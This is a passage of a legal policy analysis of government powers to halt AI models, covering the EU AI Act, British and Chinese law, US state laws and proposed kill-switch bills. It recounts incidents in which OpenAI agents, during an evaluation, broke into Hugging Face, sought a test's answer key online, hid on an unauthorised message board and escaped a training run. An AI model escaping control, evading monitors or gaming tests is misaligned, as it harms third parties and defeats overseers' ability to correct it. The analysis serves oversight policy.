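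Pistillo (2025) makes the opposing case in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, though he accepts that the question is open. The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use in the Union", and systems whose output people use there. He reads the Act as covering a company's internal systems once staff start using them, unless the company developed and used them solely for scientific research.

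This argument has two weak points when applied to an American developer. First, engineers who use a model in San Francisco are not using it in the Union, so the Commission would need to find users or output in Europe. Second, the words about a company's own use refer to AI systems, whereas Articles 92 and 93 concern providers of general-purpose models. The Commission could find some help in a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, under which the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. Helping to build the company's next product might well count as essential.

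The Commission has taken a third position. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The aim is sensible, but the legal theory looks improvised. A developer whose agent breaks into a stranger's server has not supplied anything to anyone, and a court might rule accordingly.

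Even if the Commission won that argument, withdrawal would achieve nothing, because an internal model is not on the market. The Commission would have to evaluate the model and then request safety measures, which could perhaps include suspending its use. It could also put pressure on the developer through the models the developer sells in Europe.

The Act influences training a little more than its market remedies suggest. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that, in the Commission's view, a provider's duties begin with the large pre-training run. Companies can also show compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, in which they promise to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has not. If a signatory knowingly carried on with an unacceptable training run for a future product, the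 Commission would have good evidence of a breach. But the company judges first whether the risk is acceptable, and officials may not hear about the run until it has finished.

### Britain's general powers

Britain had no frontier AI statute as of September 2026. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, depends on developers' cooperation.

British ministers' strongest power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which they did not use for the 2020 lockdown. An emergency under the Act includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom, for example by disrupting communications or the supply of money. If one has occurred or is about to occur, the government can make regulations the same day. The regulations may prohibit specified activities and allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, so they could close a data centre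 in Britain, even during a training run. Anyone who disobeyed would risk up to three months in prison or a fine.

This would suit an AI-driven attack already spreading through British banks. It would be much harder to use against a training run that worried some scientists but had harmed nobody, because ministers would have to show that an emergency was about to occur. The regulations also lapse within 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

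The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is less useful in an emergency. It lets a minister block or impose conditions on an acquisition that threatens national security, and it covers assets such as software and technical knowledge as well as companies. After calling in a deal, the minister has 30 working days to review it, with a possible extension of 45, and can freeze the deal in the meantime. A company that breaches an order can be fined up to £10 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison. A minister could use the Act to stop a developer selling its weights to a hostile buyer, but not to stop it training a model with its own staff and machines, because that is not an acquisition.

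The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in the autumn, would add powers closer to what a government would want. As introduced, it would let ministers issue national security directions to the organisations it regulates. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* says the bill would regulate most large data centres, meaning those with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs them only for itself. A minister might therefore be able to direct a data centre's owner even without a clear power over the AI developer using it. But the bill concerns network security, so a direction aimed at a model's other dangers could be challenged.

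Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed adding a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or somebody turned it into a weapon. The government resisted, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". That is true of the technology as a whole, but it is not an argument against a power to disconnect one system. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation would set out the details later, so ministers would not have a finished power when the amendment passed.

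### China's regulators

In China the main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials can keep a service off the market by not completing its registration. If a company breaks the rules after launch, officials can order it to correct the problem, then suspend the service if it refuses or the breach is serious. The fines come from other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, which now allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious breaches.

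The CAC can act quickly. On 2 July 2021 it opened a security review of Didi, a ride-hailing company that had just listed its shares in New York, and stopped it from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan under laws that included the data protection statutes. A court could have reviewed the restrictions only after they had damaged Didi's business, and Didi publicly accepted the fine.

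These rules don't cover AI that a company develops and keeps internal. The 2023 measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, does let governments close premises and stop business activities that could make an emergency worse. This might cover a training run in a data centre that was already causing harm, but officials are not known to have used the law against an AI developer.

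Chinese officials also need a precise statute less than American officials do. They can summon a company's executives for a talk, as they did with Jack Ma and his colleagues at the payments company Ant on 2 November 2020. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's record share sale the next day. A Chinese developer summoned about a training run would probably stop, even if its lawyers doubted the legal basis. The limits written into the 2023 measures may therefore be a poor guide to what the government could do in practice.

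### Reports without a halt in American states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, which the EU's Act does not mention as explicitly. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

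The definition of an incident covers loss of control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which damaged computer systems, would not qualify on that ground, though another part of the definition covers some models that deceive their developers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has gone further on verification by requiring large developers to undergo independent audits. An auditor can find that a company broke its own safety rules, but cannot order it to stop.

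Bills in California and New York would have created stronger powers, but those provisions did not become law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. The version of New York's law that the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban. A state attorney general can still seek an injunction under general laws against unlawful business practices, but has to identify a law that the developer has broken. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that several states were investigating the recent incidents.

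California's governor may be able to halt a training run under the state's Emergency Services Act, although the frontier law gives him no such power. The Act lets him declare an emergency over extreme peril to people or property, and it names cyberterrorism as a possible cause. He can then use the state's general powers to protect the public and "commandeer" private property, for which the state must pay. A state appeals court upheld the Act in 2021 against an argument like the one that had succeeded in Michigan. Using the Act to halt a training run is untested, and many of the machines are in other states. But several leading developers have their headquarters and most of their senior staff in California, where a state court could enforce the order against them.

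| Power | Who can act | Required finding | Speed | Maximum penalty | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Probably weeks, faster with interim measures | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Doubtful |
| British Civil Contingencies Act | Government ministers | An emergency is happening or about to happen | Same day | Three months in prison or a fine | Yes, in Britain |
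| British National Security and Investment Act | A minister | An acquisition threatens national security | Quick freeze, then 30 to 75 working days | £10 million or 5% of turnover, and prison | Only as part of an acquisition |
| Chinese generative AI rules | CAC and other regulators | A serious breach or refusal to correct one | Potentially days | Depends on the law breached | No |
| State frontier AI laws | Nobody can order a halt | None | None | $1 million in California, $3 million in New York | No |

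### Developers based abroad

Most of the companies that train the most capable models are American, so outside the United States these powers mainly govern access to a market. The AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based and requires foreign ones to appoint a representative in the EU. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the Commission confirmed in October that it had also sent requests to several Chinese companies. Officials can contact a developer's representative, but the representative cannot hand over weights stored in another country if the developer refuses.

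Two Italian cases show that a regulator's power over a developer depends heavily on whether the developer wants to stay in the market. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. In January 2025 the same authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority still ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so Italians could still run their own copies, which an order to the company could not recall.

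Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the British government's October amendment would give it broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Parliament can pass such a law, but a British inspector could not enter a Californian data centre without American help, so the realistic threat would be fines or exclusion from the British market. China has the same option, and its 2023 rules let the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese law.

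Keeping a model off a market protects people there from the risks of using it, but not from what the model does elsewhere. Hugging Face would have been just as exposed if OpenAI had never offered a product in Europe. A foreign government would need the cooperation of the developer or the US government to stop a dangerous training run in the United States. The Commission is therefore pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the Commission hopes for a better reception since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

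## Whether emergency powers written in advance would close the gap

At the start of December 2026, two bills before Congress would have let a federal official order an AI developer to stop work, and California's governor was asking the state legislature for a similar power. None had become law. If one did, officials would no longer have to search statutes about shortages or exports for the power to halt a model. But the proposals differ greatly, and the bill introduced in response to the attack on Hugging Face might not have covered that attack.

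### Two bills in Congress and a plan in California

Both bills are in the U.S. House of Representatives and date from 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is mostly about audits and incident reports, but section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

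The Kill Switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the session ends on 3 January. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Trahan is now rewriting it. The original version would stop states from adding new requirements that developers disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents. In November she published a summary of a version that would leave stricter state laws in force, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text had not appeared by the 29th. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she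 may go ahead without Obernolte.

By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Their Senate total is short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and their totals in both chambers are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has said existing law is enough.

California Governor Gavin Newsom published AI safety recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during and after training, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom's staff have since drafted legislation, which he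 wants passed before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on 7 December. If they do not finish in time, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

### Who could order what

This table's California column relies partly on UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a news agency's account of the recommendations.

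| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary, through the cybersecurity agency CISA | Commerce Secretary | State officials |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control |
| Possible orders | Cut off users, stop the model running, shut it down | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Immediate shutdown, or a milder step if that is enough |
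| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison | For the legislature to set |
| Court review | Petition to the Washington appeals court within 60 days | Only after a final order, except on constitutional claims | Available at once, including a temporary injunction |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | When the imminent danger has passed |

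Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must determine that one of four things has already happened:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It entered a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

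Only the second item on the list requires any harm. The fourth is very broad, because many ordinary malfunctions could be described as an AI system pursuing the wrong goal. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which offers some protection. But the list is too narrow for some emergencies. If experts expected a model to help somebody make a pathogen next week, the Secretary could not act until something on the list had happened.

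The FRONTIER Act covers harm that has not yet happened. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A developer would surely argue that "imminent" must mean more than that, and a judge might agree.

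The bills also cover different stages of a model's development and use. The Kill Switch bill lists measures that affect a system in use, such as stopping inference (the process by which a finished model produces answers), but does not mention training. The Secretary could argue that the power to "shut down" a system includes halting its training, but the bill covers systems already "developed" with a certain amount of computing power. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers development, so only that bill would clearly let an official stop a training run.

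It also delays court review the longest. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without notice if the danger left no time for it. The order would bind the company on receipt and last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within the department, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. But no court could block the order for weak evidence until the Secretary had issued a final order. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, a court might never review the evidence. An order as long as the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days, would fit within the 45-day limit.

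### The Hugging Face breach under the AI Kill Switch Act

If Congress had passed the Kill Switch bill in the spring, with the definitions its sponsors later wrote, the Secretary would have had to meet several conditions before ordering anything.

1. **The technology.** The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. According to Anadolu Agency, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more advanced model that OpenAI was still testing. Both would probably qualify.
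2. **The company.** A covered company must operate the technology, offer it to third parties, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI had not released the more advanced model, which therefore fails the last two conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market but came out in 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. On this reading, every new model is exempt until at least the January after its release.
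3. **The incident.** Nobody is known to have died, and nothing suggests damage near $100 million. The agents did use an unauthorised message board, which might count as hiding from a monitor. Whether they pursued an unintended goal is harder to say. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, wrote that the model decided the fastest way to pass its test was to find the answer key online. On his account the goal was OpenAI's, and only the method was the model's own.
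4. **The test.** None of this counts if it occurred during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation.
5. **The order.** Nobody knew whom to address until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

OpenAI would have a decent answer on the second condition even if a court treated all its GPT models as one technology, because it had not offered the internal model to anybody. The fourth condition is more open to dispute. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and an environment that 700 agents could leave to attack another company was poorly controlled. The department could also argue that the break-in took place on Hugging Face's systems, outside the test, whatever the agents were trying to achieve. That seems the better reading, since the exclusion presumably exists so that developers can provoke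 bad behaviour safely. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing $20 million a day would have a strong reason to contest the term. Broadband Breakfast and Anadolu Agency both doubt that the bill would have covered the breach.

The Secretary could fix some of this without Congress. The bill requires him to update the definitions of covered company and covered technology within 90 days and every year after that, so he could drop the revenue test for new models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that officials would also decide which incidents count, but the bill's text gives them no power to change the definition of an incident, so only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing.

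On 21 July the Secretary could have ordered OpenAI to stop running the internal model. That might still have helped, since OpenAI did not announce its own training pause until 18 August. The bill suits the escape on 20 September better in one respect, because that agent was in a training run and not obviously in a test. But the bill's conditions about release and revenue would still have applied.

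### The same breach under the other proposals

The FRONTIER Act has no revenue condition for emergency orders and expressly covers internal use, so OpenAI would have had fewer grounds for arguing that an order did not apply to it. The Act's definition also clearly covers an autonomous cyberattack by a model that had evaded control. The size of the harm would have been harder to establish, because the Commerce Secretary would have had to find a material risk that a similar escape would injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. That finding would have been arguable, since hundreds of agents had just broken into a real company, but a court reviewing a final order would want more evidence than the first attack.

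A commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, argues that it would let the government "see a lot, but still only act on large events". It seems right that the government would see a lot. Loss of control of a model is a reportable incident under the bill even if nobody is hurt, and the commentary takes that to include any escape from a testing environment. But "only act on large events" is slightly unfair, because the Secretary could also act on a foreseeable risk of one.

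California's trigger fits the breach best, because a serious risk of losing human control would be enough to meet it. But CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would use the power when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system, and Saxena writes that the developer must be unable or unwilling to contain it. OpenAI began containing its agents as soon as it identified them. State officials would probably have had nothing to order unless they thought OpenAI's measures were failing, and they would have needed their own information to know that.

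### What powers granted beforehand have achieved elsewhere

The largest statistical test is evidence against the view, held by the crisis lawyers of 2008, that broad powers written in advance would save governments from acting too late. About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries by how easily their constitutions let a government declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gains. They then looked at how many people died in natural disasters, controlling for the severity of the disasters.

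Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. They had not expected this, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen themselves. Basic rights also suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare.

The result is a warning about misuse, but it is weak evidence that emergency powers lead to more deaths. Countries with fragile institutions may both write stronger powers and handle floods badly, and controlling for a disaster's severity cannot fully remove that problem. Rescuing people from an earthquake also does not usually require a constitutional power to command them. A statute that lets one official halt one company's model is also much narrower than a general state of emergency.

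Aviation offers a closer comparison, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long had clear power to ground an aircraft at once. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. China grounded the model on 11 March and the European Union on the 12th. The FAA followed on the 13th, saying that new evidence linked the two crashes. Airlines obeyed immediately, and the aircraft stayed out of service in the United States for twenty months. The FAA's clear power made the order effective, but its officials still acted later than those in China and Europe.

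Exercises could reveal the same kind of hesitation before a real emergency. CISA held its first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024 and another that September. The playbook it published in January 2025 is about companies voluntarily sharing information with the government. An exercise in which a developer refused to switch off its model would show more, particularly if government lawyers had to name the statute they would rely on and someone recorded how long that took.

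### The case against a shutdown power

The most serious objection is that an official will misuse the power. A federal judge found in August that the Trump administration had used a national security law to punish Anthropic for criticising it, and both federal bills would give that administration new powers. The Kill Switch bill is the more worrying. The Secretary would have to report the reasons for an order to Congress but not to the company, and the order would have no end date. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. An official with a grudge could also easily misuse the phrase about unintended goals.

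Lieu replied, in a statement quoted by Roll Call, that the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". His point about process has some merit, because the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June gave no reasons.

The FRONTIER Act goes further to meet this objection. A provisional order would have to state its preliminary basis and the conditions for lifting it, and a final order would need written factual findings. Congress would receive a copy within three days. Section 8 would also become the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In Justice Robert Jackson's terms, a President who then tried to use the Defense Production Act for that purpose would be acting against the will of Congress, with his power at its lowest. A developer could go straight to court to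 stop him.

This ban is weak because it depends on the official's reason. A future Commerce Secretary who wanted to avoid section 8 could send another letter like the one in June and cite exports or military intelligence, or claim that the risk was serious but not catastrophic. The developer would then have to prove the real reason. The 45 days without ordinary court review are also hard to defend on the bill's own logic. David Dyzenhaus would probably call them a grey hole, since a company would have procedures to follow but no independent judge to test the facts. Under California's alternative, orders would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend them.

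The free-market policy analyst Adam Thierer objects more broadly to precautionary rules of every kind. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that if governments base policy on fear of the worst outcomes, the best outcomes will never arrive. Applied to a shutdown power, his argument implies that customers will not build on a model that the government can switch off overnight, and that investors will not pay to train it. Legion LegalTech's complaint in June gives some idea of the harm. But Legion was harmed under existing law, so a shutdown under a written procedure should be compared with one under an improvised legal theory. Thierer's argument is stronger against the cap on recursive self-improvement, which could restrict research indefinitely before anything had gone wrong.

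A shutdown could also cause harm if hospitals or banks relied on the model. The Kill Switch bill would require the Secretary, when writing the general rules, to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving services to an earlier version of the model. An emergency order would only have to be proportionate.

A law of this kind could also make people feel safer than they should. A company could meet the yearly rules on shutdown capability and treat that as evidence that its model was safe to run. Legislators might think they had dealt with AI risk and lose interest in testing. Supporters of the bill make a more modest claim. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that "no law guarantees" that the companies with the most powerful models can currently shut them down. That is a good reason to require the capability, as long as nobody mistakes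 it for a safety test.

### What a statute cannot supply

The hardest objection to answer is that officials may not know in time that a trigger has been met. One trigger in the Kill Switch bill is that a system has concealed something from its monitors, in which case nobody would know to report it. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the July attack to identify its own agents, and under the bill it would then have had another 15 days to tell the government. California would cut the reporting deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which would help, but any deadline starts only when the company notices the incident.

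The FRONTIER Act comes nearest to providing for detection. The largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed auditor with access to their records at any time. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. This would give officials a source of warnings that does not depend on the company's willingness to disclose the risk. Its value would depend on the auditor's independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. The recommendations suggest that the state might assign auditors itself.

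A statute can create a post for an expert without ensuring that the government has someone qualified to fill it. The Kill Switch bill would give the decision to a department whose cybersecurity agency knows a great deal about network attacks but has much less experience of judging what a new model might do. The bill authorises no money for hiring. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would have to consult but could overrule. In the House, Moran and others have founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that, according to Lau and colleagues, will act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction. It can advise Congress on what went wrong but cannot give orders to companies.

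A shutdown order also works only if someone can carry it out. According to Anadolu Agency, the developer would control the "kill switch", and the government would have no direct access to the developer's servers. This is probably enough for a model that customers reach over the internet. Anthropic switched off two such models within hours in June. It is less certain that a company could find and stop all of a thousand agents that had already reached other people's machines. California's proposal that developers demonstrate their shutdown procedures would at least show which developers had tried to make that possible.

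Emergency powers would still not reach models whose weights had already been published, as happened with DeepSeek's in Italy. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model and new models trained on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people knowingly acting with them. It would not bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights.
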